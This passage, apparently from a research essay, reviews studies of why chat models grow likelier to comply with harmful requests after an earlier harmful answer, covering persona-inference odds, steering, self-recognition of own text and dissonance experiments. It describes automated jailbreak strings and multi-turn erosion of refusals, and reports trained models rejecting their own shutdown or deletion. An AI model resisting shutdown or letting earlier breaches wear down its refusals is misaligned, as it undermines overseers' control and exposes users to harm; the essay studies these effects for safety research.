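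| 3 | 91,125 : 99 | 99.9% | 90% |

One breach raises the chance of another tenfold, even though the likelier explanation, at 69%, is still that a refusing assistant has slipped.

The size of the effect depends on how much the answer reveals about the assistant's character. If assistants that usually refuse harmful requests granted the first request 60% of the time, a harmful answer to it would raise the odds that the assistant is a compliant one by a factor of only 1.5, and the chance of compliance with a plainly harmful request would rise from 2.9% to 3.3%. The effect should weaken in the same way when the answer has a reason unrelated to the assistant's character. Developers already use this principle in training, where it is called inoculation prompting.

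The starting odds also matter. With odds of 1 to 9,999, the chance of compliance is 2% at first, 2.4% after one breach, 17% after two and 81% after three. The account can therefore explain a model that barely changes after one breach but usually complies after several. This flexibility also means that finding no effect after a single breach would not refute the account.

Refusals count as evidence too. With the original odds, a refusal after one breach lowers the chance of compliance from 30% to 6%, and the order of the two doesn't matter. But Jordan found that Opus 5 complied more often after refusing a larger request. To explain this, we would have to add a third character, perhaps an assistant who refuses excessive requests and grants moderate ones. Such an assistant is quite plausible, but we would be adding it after seeing the result.

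Inference from the assistant's own answers sorts conversations into bad ones and good ones, but it doesn't make the assistant worse on average as conversations get longer. If users make two equally harmful requests in each of 1,000 conversations, about 29 conversations contain a harmful first answer, and 30% of those, or between eight and nine, also contain a harmful second one. About 2% of the other 971, or roughly 20, contain a harmful answer only on the second turn, so the second-turn total is again about 29.

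In the adversarial conversations that Salmani and Lewis studied, the assistant got worse on average, so inference of this kind can't fully explain the decline. Either the user's messages also changed the model's predictions about the assistant, or the requests became easier to grant, or something other than character caused the decline.

The formula treats a harmful answer as something the assistant did, although in many experiments the researcher typed it in. An ideal reasoner who knew this would ignore the answer, since it is no evidence about the assistant, but a language model may not. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with simulated people. Models learn largely from records of what people happened to do, so when a researcher changes the treatment in a simulated experiment, the unstated traits of the simulated participants can change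 with it. For example, a model asked to play shoppers at a costly store might make them richer than shoppers at a cheap one, even if the researcher meant to assign the stores at random. If models infer the Assistant's traits in the same way, a harmful answer inserted by a researcher should affect later answers much as one the assistant gave itself would.

### Fitting the idea to data

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) expressed the idea as an equation and fitted it to post-trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with seven to nine billion parameters. They chose five personas that such models normally avoid: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they had 1,000 questions about whether the model would make a given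 statement.

The final question came after 0 to 128 others, each already answered as the persona would answer it. The experiment measured the probability that the model gave to the persona's answer to the final question. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by repeating the most common earlier answer and had to use what the answers had in common.

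Bigelow and colleagues also steered the models. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They found the direction by taking the average activations for answers that matched the persona and subtracting the average for answers that did not. Their equation combines both influences:

log odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*).

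The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds that the persona is the right one, against everything else. Zero means even odds. On the right:

- *b* is the log odds with no examples and no steering, and is negative for a persona the model normally avoids.
- *N* is the number of answered examples, and *γ* sets how much evidence they supply.
- *α* is a discount for repetition. At zero every example counts in full, and as it approaches one, later examples add less and less.
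- *m* is the strength of the steering, negative when it pushes away from the persona, and *a* is the change in log odds per unit of strength.

They interpret examples as evidence about the persona, and steering as a change in how probable the persona was before the examples. They treat the probability of the persona as equal to the probability of its answer, which is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

Invented values show how the equation behaves. Let *b* be −4, *γ* be 2 and *α* be 0.5, with no steering. The probability of the persona's answer is 2% with no examples, 12% with one, 50% with four, 88% with nine and 98% with sixteen. Plotted against *N*^(1−*α*), these values trace an S-shaped or sigmoid curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens. The persona becomes more likely than not at the switching point,

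*N** = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−*α*)),

which here is four examples. Steering towards the persona that adds 2 to the log odds brings the switching point down to one example, and the same amount of steering away from it pushes it up to nine.

(The two assistants in the table follow almost the same equation, with *b* = −4.6, *γ* = 3.8 and *α* = 0, which puts the switch between the first breach and the second. The difference is that a refusing assistant there can slip and a complying one can occasionally refuse.)

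The models behaved much as the equation predicts, with S-shaped curves that steering shifted to the left or right. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, leaving out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and then predicting the results for those. The predictions correlated with the models' actual probabilities at 0.98 for Llama, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For the switching point, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97. The equation did equally well on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which began to match the personas after only a few examples. Very strong steering was an exception, because it pushed the answers towards an even split between "Yes" and "No" however many examples came before.

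### What the fit does not show

Bigelow and colleagues got nearly the same fit, a correlation of 0.96, on a task that involves no persona. They gave the models sentences from financial news, labelled positive, neutral or negative, with the labels systematically swapped so that the models had to learn the new scheme from examples. The models needed many more examples for this than for the personas, but the same equation described their progress. The equation therefore describes how evidence for a pattern builds up, whether the pattern is a narcissistic persona or a swapped set of labels, and a good fit does not by itself show that the model is revising its inference about who is speaking. A defender of the continuation account could accept all these results and say that the model had learned which answers go with which questions.

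The discount *α* also weakens the Bayesian interpretation a little. If the examples were independent evidence, Bayes' rule, applied strictly, would count each one in full. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the discount because earlier work had found that models learn from context at a diminishing rate. It describes what models do reasonably well, but the idea of inferring a character did not predict it.

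The 0.98 correlation also came from an easier test than it might seem. The equation predicted results for steering strengths left out of the fit, but only at numbers of examples the fit had included. The test did not involve using the first ten examples to predict what would happen after a hundred. Since the models often adopted the persona quickly and then kept it, many of the data points are near 100%, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

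The main question about a breach is what happens after one example, and the data provide little evidence on this. Each point is an average over 100 different sequences of questions. The series includes *N* = 1, so we know roughly what one example does on average, but not whether the equation describes any single conversation. Bigelow and colleagues note that the equation fits averages better than it fits the raw data.

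Their examples are also answers to a questionnaire, and a model that says it would manipulate people may not help someone do it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) suggests that the gap between what models say and what they do can be wide. Giving models a persona changed how they described themselves. But when the models described themselves in one conversation and did a related task in another, the persona did not restore the link between self-description and behaviour in any model, though there was a partial improvement on sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The link may be stronger within a single conversation, where the earlier answers are still in the context, but answering twenty questions like a psychopath still doesn't show that a model would act like one.

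Two other studies come closer to separating the effect of a character from the effect of a pattern. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) induced historical personas by placing facts about a person's life in the context as questions and answers, and compared these with control facts in the same chat format. On its measure of how far the context made the model favour historically held positions, matching facts about the person scored 0.88, shuffled ones 0.67 and facts from Wikipedia 0.33. A coherent person thus had some influence beyond the format and the kind of material, but it was modest, since the shuffled facts already produced most of the effect.

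*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants take on traits from the human characters in stories, particularly those who most resemble an assistant. In the stories, different characters reacted differently to a trigger, such as being forbidden to recommend something. To test whether the model was only matching the assistant-like turns before the trigger, the experimenters moved the trigger to the first message. The model still reacted like the more assistant-like character.

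Because there were no earlier turns to copy, that result is good evidence that a model can select behaviour by its fit with a character. However, the reaction was less frequent than in longer conversations, so earlier turns may also contribute. The traits also came from stories rather than from the assistant's own actions, so the result supports the character-inference account's first claim, that models connect behaviour with characters, more strongly than its second, that a breach changes which character the model expects.

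### Answers that fit no character

If the Assistant's traits largely explain what a chat model writes, its answers should mostly be ones that some character might give, but some are not. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that the sum was right. It then began its answer by saying that the sum was wrong, and immediately corrected itself and apologised.

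Their best guess is that the model was trying and failing to combine the belief that the Assistant knows arithmetic with the belief that it answers "No" to such simple questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. They compare the model to an actor who has received contradictory stage directions. This is possible, but shallow training offers a simpler explanation. If post-training has made "No" a likely opening for such questions, the model will sometimes write it regardless of what it has just concluded, and the rest of the answer then has to continue from there. The example also counts against the view that an assistant's last statement settles what it will say next, since this one reversed itself twice in a few lines.

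Ordinary blunders are less of a problem, because a model can portray a knowledgeable assistant and still be bad at counting letters or comparing decimals. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues point out that when a character in a novel says water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. The line would count against their account only if it served some purpose other than portraying the character.

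Strings of near-gibberish are harder for this account to explain. In 2023, researchers used an automated search to find sequences of words and symbols that make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. No sensible reader would take such a string as a sign that the assistant is unscrupulous, and Marks and colleagues doubt that the model does. They suggest that the strings exploit faults in the model and corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might change how a character behaves. The search selects strings that make the response begin compliantly, and they say the model then infers from this opening that the Assistant is complying and continues accordingly.

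Marks and colleagues' reply defends the persona selection model by dividing the process into two steps. In the first, the corrupted opening turns a refusal into compliance without any inference about character. Character inference enters only in the second, where the response continues in the direction it has taken, and autoregressive consistency also explains that step. So by their account, a model can begin to comply for reasons unrelated to any inference about who is speaking. If gibberish can cause this, perhaps a harmful answer earlier in the transcript can too.

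### Whether any result could count against the account

A more general worry is that this explanation can fit any result by positing a suitable character. If a model complies again after a breach, one could say it has inferred an unscrupulous assistant, and if it refuses, that it has inferred a conscientious one who regrets the slip. Even the gibberish could, with some effort, be interpreted as a sign that the assistant wants to please.

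A reader who commented on the essay by Marks and colleagues made this point about the insecure code. If the trained model had not become malicious, the reader argued, one could have said that the persona selection model predicted this, because most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know any better. Predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence than explanations after the fact.

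One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples did not look like honest mistakes. The model had only a few lines to fill in, and those lines always contained a security hole. The author estimated that about a sixth of the examples made files accessible to everyone, although nobody had asked for that. The critic was not persuaded that this was so unusual among careless programmers, but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

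In the formula, the direction in which the odds change depends only on whether malicious people are more likely than others to write insecure code. The critic argues that malicious programmers are so rare that such code usually comes from someone else, but their rarity is already included in the starting odds, which the model had before the training. Similarly, a single breach in the table raised the chance of compliance from 3% to 30%, though the refusing assistant remained the more probable of the two. The critic is right, however, that the size of the change is open to dispute unless somebody sets the probabilities beforehand.

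How much the formula rules out depends on what we allow a character to do. If every character complies at a fixed rate, the probability of a series of breaches and refusals does not depend on their order, and the average compliance rate does not drift from turn to turn. The formula then rules out little else, because Bruno de Finetti's theorem shows that any endless series of yes-or-no outcomes whose probability does not depend on their order can be described as a mixture of fixed-rate characters. The formula also allows a character's rate to change with the conversation, and in that case it is compatible with any pattern of breaches and refusals.

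Marks and colleagues allow for such changes. One possibility they consider is that the model simulates a whole story around the Assistant, and they mention *Breaking Bad*, the television series about a man's gradual corruption. In a story like that, the first bad act makes worse ones likely, and it matters whether a refusal comes before or after a breach. The character's initial traits would not predict the decline. This may be a good description of how some conversations go wrong, but it removes the only two predictions the simple version made.

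The same difficulty affects the account's claim about the inside of the model. *R²A* (2026) restates the persona selection model as an equation with two steps, in which the context selects a persona state and that state then organises the whole response. It adds that the equation describes how behaviour comes about and does not require separate parts of the model to carry out the two steps. That is sensible for predicting behaviour, but it leaves open whether the character-inference account is right about what happens inside the model.

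Marks and colleagues are fairly open about these limits. They say the Assistant need not be one coherent character across contexts, that models sometimes drop out of character, and that they do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. They are confident that personas are important to how current assistants behave, but less confident that this will remain true as post-training grows. These qualifications are reasonable, but each also makes the account harder to refute.

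The inference explanation is stronger when someone can establish beforehand what an act reveals. For example, before training the model, anyone could have checked the pre-training text to see whether writers who use old bird names also tend to live in a country of 38 states. For breaches, someone would similarly need to estimate in advance how strongly one kind of harmful answer goes with another in human writing. If helping with forgery goes with helping with fraud but not with cruelty to animals, a model that has helped with a forgery should become more likely to help with fraud but hardly more likely to help with cruelty to animals.

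The account may also be wrong to treat the Assistant as one character among many. In a public exchange with the philosopher David Chalmers, Lindsey pointed to an apparent symmetry between the Assistant and John F. Kennedy, whom a model can also play. The essay *role playing vs self modelling*, which discusses the exchange, grants that the simulator and role-play pictures are useful but moves away from them. If the symmetry holds, a harmful answer should affect the Assistant's next line just as a reckless remark affects a simulated Kennedy's, even though the model normally speaks as the Assistant.

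## The case that the model treats earlier answers as its own acts

A model playing John F. Kennedy can infer from a reckless line that this Kennedy is reckless. According to the own-act account, a model that has just written a reckless line as the Assistant also draws a conclusion about itself. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people similarly learn about their own attitudes by observing what they do.

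The own-act account predicts something new only if the model marks some of the text in its context as its own and weights that text differently. Otherwise, "I am unscrupulous" leads to the same next answer as "this assistant is unscrupulous". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful answer adds 2 to the log odds of another one if the model recognises it as its own, and 1 if it does not. A 5% chance of compliance would then rise to 28% after an answer the model recognises and to 13% after one it does not. Character inference alone predicts the same rise after both answers, provided that both appear in the Assistant's turn and reveal the same amount about its character.

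Earlier answers reach the model only as text in its context, so it has no memory of having written them. It must recognise them as its own from clues in that text, such as the marker that opens an assistant turn or how closely the wording matches what it would have written.

### Recognition through confidence

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a clue in how confidently models predict text. They measured the entropy of the model's predictions,

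H = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*),

which sums over every possible next token *y*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. An even choice between two tokens gives 0.69, in units called nats.

Five post-trained models answered the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee, and each model then read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. One model writing more predictable prose cannot explain this result, because all five read the same texts.

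The role markers had a separate effect. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the lowest entropy on its own text whether the answers appeared in an assistant turn, in a user turn or without dialogue formatting, but the gap between its own text and other text was widest in the assistant turn. The base version showed almost no gap on the same texts. Models with about two billion parameters also showed hardly any gap, even after post-training, while those with about 70 billion showed a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

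G. and Lindsey also followed one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, through the stages of its post-training. The base model did not distinguish its own text. After training on example answers, its entropy was lower on its own text than on other models' text in assistant turns, but higher elsewhere. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made it lower in all three formats, and reinforcement learning widened the gap a little. The first two methods use text that the model did not write, so a model can come to recognise its own output without training on it. G. and Lindsey call this surprising and have no complete explanation.

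This is the best evidence that authorship makes some difference to a post-trained model. The difference appears when developers begin training the Assistant, which fits the own-act account. But the difference is in the model's confidence, and a model can be more confident about its own text without having any concept of itself.

### Why low surprise needs no self-concept

The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A model samples its tokens from its own probabilities, so their average surprise equals the entropy H(*p*). When the model reads text from a source with different probabilities *q*, the average surprise is H(*q*) + D(*q* ‖ *p*), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. For example, if a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, the average surprise is 0.33 for words it writes itself and 1.20 for words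 from a writer who uses each half the time.

Models respond to surprise in a regular way. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to fixed texts and found that the relative change in entropy roughly followed

ΔH/H ≈ *a* × (S − H)/H + *β*,

where S is the surprise of the added token and H the entropy just before it. If *a* were 0.2 and *β* zero, a token twice as surprising as expected would raise the entropy by 20%. The value of *a* was similar in the base model and the post-trained one. Steering the post-trained model's activations towards those typical of surprising tokens raised its entropy, which suggests that the internal record of surprise helps to cause the change.

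A model that becomes more confident whenever recent text has been easy to predict will tend to be more confident after its own text, because that text is easy for it to predict. This doesn't require the model to represent who wrote the text. Similarly, a spellchecker built from one novelist's books would flag fewer words in her next novel than in other people's, even though it has no concept of a novelist.

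Surprise does not fully explain the changes in entropy. In chat format, *β* was strongly negative, so entropy fell even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. This effect comes from the format, not from who wrote the text. A test more relevant to the own-act account had the post-trained model read conversations in the same format, with assistant turns written either by itself or by a smaller model. The internal directions that encoded entropy and surprise were nearly unrelated in the two cases, so the model's internal state depends quite broadly on whether the text is its own. But steering along the entropy directions found in its own text barely changed its confidence, and nobody has shown that these directions affect whether it refuses.

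G. and Lindsey asked harmless questions, so we can only infer what their result implies for a breach. Lower entropy after the model's own text concentrates probability on whatever was already likely, whether that is compliance or refusal. If a model would refuse the next request 80% of the time, squaring both probabilities and rescaling them would raise the refusal rate to 94%. The result is therefore weaker evidence about breaches than it first appears, because greater confidence could make a second harmful answer less likely as easily as more likely.

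The other difficulty is that a breach is, by definition, something the model does not normally write. If the model refuses a request 95% of the time, refusing has a surprise of 0.05 nats and complying has a surprise of 3.0 nats. Judged by surprise, the opening of a genuine breach looks like somebody else's writing, though the rest of the answer may be easy to predict once it has begun. If surprise is the main clue to authorship, the model will be worst at recognising the acts that the own-act account is about. This problem would not arise with borderline requests, which the model grants about half the time.

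### Recognition on request

Models can also report whether part of an answer came from somewhere else. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that researchers might have written the beginning of its answer, and asked it afterward whether they had. To find out what its reports depended on, G. and Lindsey altered the model's stored calculations for the user's question. In one case, the user had asked the model to think of a food and it had chosen one freely. When they replaced the stored calculations with those for a question about haggis, the model reported that the beginning of its own answer had been inserted. They produced such false alarms on all eight topics tested. The reverse swap made the model miss real insertions on the five topics where it had reliably detected them.

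The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it. The model was apparently comparing the answer with the question at that point, rather than using a judgement it had made while writing. G. and Lindsey then split the effect of the replacement into a part along the directions for entropy and surprise and a remainder. The first part did not change the verdict, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. Explicit recognition therefore uses a different mechanism from the one that changes the model's confidence.

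In an ordinary conversation, nobody asks the model who wrote its previous answer. If it makes the explicit comparison only when it needs to, it may not classify a harmful answer as its own before writing the next one. A user who says "you already helped me with this" might prompt the comparison, but G. and Lindsey did not test this. The models they studied were also well behind today's leading models.

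### What the model claims as its own

In a companion study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked it directly whether the author was "Me" or "Someone else". The model gave "Me" a probability of about 85% for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. It was about as likely to claim summaries that the base model had written. Its answer therefore seems to depend on whether it could have written the text.

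Surprise alone cannot explain these classifications. The model had very low entropy on text it had memorised, such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, but still classified it as text it had not written.

The rest of the study used instructions to vary the persona. The model wrote summaries as a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and 19 other characters, then judged summaries both as each character and as the ordinary Assistant. As the Assistant, it gave "Me" a probability of 89% for the librarian's text and 5% for the pirate's, although the same parameters had produced both. The model thus recognises the Assistant's voice rather than everything the same network wrote.

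If the model counts text as its own only when it fits the Assistant, it has to recognise a character before it can recognise itself. Text continuation and inference about the self are then less separate explanations than they seemed. The effect of a harmful answer is also hard to predict. If the answer has the usual helpful tone, the model might treat it as the Assistant's, or it might not, because the Assistant does not give such answers. G. varied the voice of the text but not its morality, so either is possible.

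Other results suggest that the Assistant is not just one character among many. For personas far from the Assistant, the best available predictor of whether persona *e* would claim a text was

H_Assistant(text) − H_*e*(text),

which is how much less uncertain the model is about the text as that persona than as the Assistant. The dragon, for instance, tends to claim a text that the model finds easier to predict as a dragon than as the Assistant. G. tried 22 other references in the Assistant's place. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the Assistant remained among the three best.

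G. speculates that the model performs a Bayesian comparison in which the Assistant stands in for "someone else". The overall prediction was only moderately good, with a correlation of 0.47 on personas left out of the fit. Still, the finding counts against a full symmetry between the Assistant and a simulated Kennedy, because the Assistant is a standard for the other personas and none of them is a standard for it. But the Assistant could be the default standard without being the model's self, simply because post-training has made its voice the most familiar.

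G. could make the model say it had written nearly every summary or almost none, whoever the real author was, by steering along a direction related to entropy. This worked when the steering acted on the text before the summary, while steering on the summary itself only made the model deny writing its own work. The model's sense of authorship therefore depends partly on the preceding context. Researchers disagree, though, about how widely models can recognise their own writing. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, cite a study of ten models that seldom did so more often than chance.

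### Writing an essay and changing an opinion

A model's ability to recognise its own answers supports the own-act account only if the model also draws conclusions from them. The closest experiment concerns opinions. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard method from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the view they defended, mainly when they believe they chose to write it.

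In the first of two experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. After each essay, it was told to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge, and then it rated Putin on four questions. Its ratings still moved strongly toward the essay's position.

The second experiment, with 900 conversations, tested whether choice mattered. Half the time Lehr and colleagues simply ordered the essay. In the other half they told the model that it could freely choose between a positive and a negative essay, but that one kind would help them more because they already had plenty of the other. The average ratings, in standard deviations, were:

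| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the neutral essay, the favourable one raised the rating by 0.95 when the model was ordered to write it and by 1.24 when it chose to. The hostile essay lowered the rating by 0.81 when ordered and by 1.09 when chosen. Choice therefore made the shift about a third larger in both directions, and both increases were statistically significant. But ordered essays still produced about three quarters of the shift that chosen ones did, which Lehr and colleagues acknowledge is unusual in people. They suggest that the essay's tone simply carrying over, which they call a context window effect, may explain part of the shift that occurred without choice.

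Better essays do not seem to explain the effect of choice. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were, and adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the result.

Lehr and colleagues point out that their effects are far larger than those in human experiments, but the comparison is misleading because repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people. The difference in ratings between the two kinds of Putin essay, divided by the spread of the ratings, was 3.2 without choice and 4.2 with it. The same shift on the rating scale would produce a smaller figure in a human experiment, where the ratings are more spread out.

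Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, disputed this interpretation. They repeated the first experiment three times, sometimes letting the model write the essay and sometimes supplying one in the user's message. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the essay's position in every condition, even when the user had supplied the essay. The model therefore doesn't need to write the essay for its ratings to shift, and text continuation alone could produce much of the effect.

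Cummins and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. All of the text does enter the same context, but G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models treat text differently according to who wrote it and whose turn it is in (they did not test GPT-4o). Finding an effect in every condition also does not show that the effect is equally strong in all of them. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the free-choice experiment, which was the main evidence for something beyond carry-over. Their objection that small changes in wording often alter a model's answers for no interesting reason does apply to that result, because the two instructions differed in wording as well as in the freedom they offered. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reported new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence,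 and pointed out that they had described the behaviour as mimicry, not as a sign of sentience.

Even if the effect of choice is real, it doesn't require a self. Someone who volunteers to praise Putin is more likely to admire him than someone whose employer orders it. A model that infers what kind of assistant is speaking would therefore also infer more from a chosen essay than from an assigned one. The experiment is evidence against simple copying of tone, but it doesn't show whether the model treats the essay as its own act or only as evidence about the speaker.

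The GPT-4o essay experiment resembles a breach in that the model does something and its later answers change. But those answers are opinions, and writing an essay about a politician does not normally break a rule. When GPT-4o refused to write an essay, the researchers discarded the conversation and started again, so the data can't show whether writing one objectionable essay makes the model more willing to write another.

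### Self-descriptions that change choices

Another part of the account is that a model's beliefs about itself affect its behavior. Hao and Ho (2026) tested this in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* by training versions of five open-weight models, each on one of five answers to what "I" refers to: the model's parameters, the running process, the whole family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what it was and when it would cease to exist. The researchers removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention, or a value.

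The trained models then had to approve or reject a proposal to end one of these five things. Models that identified with their parameters rejected deleting them 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. For the other four, rejection of the matching proposal rose by 52 points (process), 27 (family), 8 (goal) and 24 (preferences). Rejection of non-matching proposals mostly fell, so the training had not made the models more defensive in general.

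Models trained to identify with their parameters acted on what that definition implied about survival. They approved their own shutdown, which included deleting those parameters, in 74% of cases when an identical copy would survive elsewhere, but in 18% when an unrelated model would replace them. This is evidence that they were not just favouring any option that mentioned parameters after training on a thousand statements about them.

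Hao and Ho give fairly good evidence that a model's self-description can guide choices that the description doesn't cover. Character inference can also explain this, since the training may have taught the model to portray an AI that cares about its parameters. Hao and Ho also tested only the model's stated choices between listed options, and they trained each version only once.

Hao and Ho do not show how a breach would change the model's self-description. They changed it by training, as in the experiments with insecure code and bird names, rather than by placing one answer in the context. Their statements also concerned what the model is, while the conclusion from a breach would be about its character. They mention earlier research that comes closer, in which models trained to claim consciousness developed new preferences about shutdown and monitoring, but that also involved training.

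### Whether self-descriptions are about the model itself

If models drew conclusions from their own acts, we might expect a model's self-description to fit it better than it fits other models. Blandfort and Pawar found little sign of this. They tested 12 models in nine evaluations of behaviors such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking policies, and asked the models to predict how often they would show each behavior. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school subject when the user objected. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

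When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But a model's predictions about capable AI agents in general matched its own behaviour just as well (0.28), and the average of other models' predictions about themselves matched it better (0.35). Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than the other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Larger models were not detectably better at this.

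In some of these evaluations, all the models behaved alike, so there was little for a model to know about itself. In others, especially those where models acted as agents with tools, behaviour differed a great deal between models, so the failure there is more informative. In one weak exception, the predictions based on the exact questions still added a little after Blandfort and Pawar allowed for what the other models' behaviour already predicted.

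Models consistently predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description. A model would have to overcome this favourable view of itself to conclude from a breach that it was unscrupulous. However, the models made these predictions in conversations where they had not recently misbehaved, so the results show a model's initial view of itself but not how much one harmful answer could change it.

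These findings are compatible with Hao and Ho's, because a self-description can influence behaviour even when it is inaccurate, as it can in people. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow self-predictions but changed the behaviour too, so the new self-descriptions partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning. For the own-act account to hold, a model must treat its own record differently from somebody else's, but its self-knowledge need not be accurate.

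Blandfort and Pawar come closest to testing that requirement. They gave models a record of their measured behaviour in some situations and asked them to predict their behaviour in others. The record raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model given the same record reached 0.28, and models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. But the records were tables of rates, not answers in the model's own turns, and the models only had to predict what they would do. A harmful answer in the conversation might still affect a model in ways that its predictions about itself do not reveal.

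## Whether the effect depends on the speaker, the topic and the reason for the breach

An experimenter can keep the words of a harmful answer fixed and vary who said them, what the next request is about, and why the assistant gave the answer. The two accounts predict different results for each change. Much of the evidence comes from studies of writing style, exam questions and training, so it shows more about which differences models can respond to than about what they do after a breach.

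### Who said it

Suppose a transcript contains a page of advice on forging documents, either in the assistant's turn or pasted in by the user from a website, and the user then makes a new harmful request. The strict form of the continuation account predicts the same rise in compliance in both cases, because the text is the same and, on this account, the model doesn't track who is speaking. The character-inference account predicts a larger rise when the page is in the assistant's turn, since a page the user pasted in reveals little about the assistant. The own-act account also predicts this, with the largest rise when the model actually generated the page.

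A looser version of the continuation account can also allow for a difference between speakers, since a model that copies the words after earlier assistant markers will copy more from the assistant's turns than from the user's. A speaker effect would therefore rule out only the strict version. Finding no speaker effect would count against more accounts, because both rival accounts require one.

People adjust how they speak to suit the person they are talking to. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested whether language models do the same. They gave 16 Gemma and Llama models the first five turns of human conversations from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and had each model continue as one of the speakers. The models usually matched the length and vocabulary of the previous turn more closely than a random line from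 the same collection did, and often more closely than the original human reply did.

They also compared the model's first turn with each of the five turns before it. The second and fourth of these belonged to the speaker whose part the model had taken. People's lines resemble their own earlier lines more than the other person's, so in the original conversations the similarity rose and fell from turn to turn. The models' lines showed a similar pattern on most measures, but the models were much more likely than people to repeat names from the latest turn.

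Even base models, which have no Assistant persona, seem to treat the lines of the speaker they are continuing differently from the other speaker's. This counts against the strict continuation account, but it is weak evidence for inference about character. In a radio interview, one person asks short questions and the other gives long answers, and a model could pick up that alternation without inferring what either person is like. Blevins and colleagues measured only style. They think the models adapt because pre-training rewards text consistent with its context, and they leave open whether models keep speakers apart in open-ended dialogue.

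Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They put each of 150 texts into an assistant message, a user message and a system message (which holds a developer's standing instructions), and compared the activations of 25 open-weight models. In 13 of the models, activations for the assistant version differed from those for the other two versions, which were similar to each other. The researchers call this difference a self-index. It depends on whose turn contains the text, so it can appear even when the model did not write the text. In these 13 models, a harmful answer that an experimenter has typed into the assistant's turn should therefore already produce this difference.

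The difference also affected the models' predictions. Li and colleagues measured how much a model's next-token predictions changed when a text moved into the assistant's turn, and divided this by the change when the text moved between the user's turn and the system message. The median ratio was 0.46 in the 12 models without a self-index, 1.3 in the six that had one but could not identify which messages were theirs, and 5.1 in the seven that could. In Qwen3.8-27B, one of those seven, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept its full size to the end of the message, while the difference between the user and system versions halved. If the effect of a breach depends on this index, there should be a clear speaker effect in some models and little or none in others.

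Whether the index influences an answer depends on the task. In one guessing game, a message announced that its writer had chosen the secret number, and the model had to use the message's role to work out whether it was the writer. When Li and colleagues replaced the few components of the activations that carried the index, the four models that could play reliably tended to switch to the other player's part. The same edits did not disturb simpler tasks, such as multiplying two numbers, which the models still got right at least 93% of the time. Deciding whether to refuse might depend on the source of an earlier message, as the game does, or it might be as unaffected as multiplication.

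Telling a model that it wrote an argument can also make it more likely to accept that argument. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, asked seven models multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written on instruction in a separate session. On average, the models abandoned the right answer 48.7% of the time when the argument was anonymous and 55.7% of the time when the researchers added a note that the model had written it earlier. The note raised the rate in all seven models, by 0.5 to 18.7 percentage points. The increase was smallest in Llama 3.1 8B, which abandoned the right answer 97% of the time even without the note.

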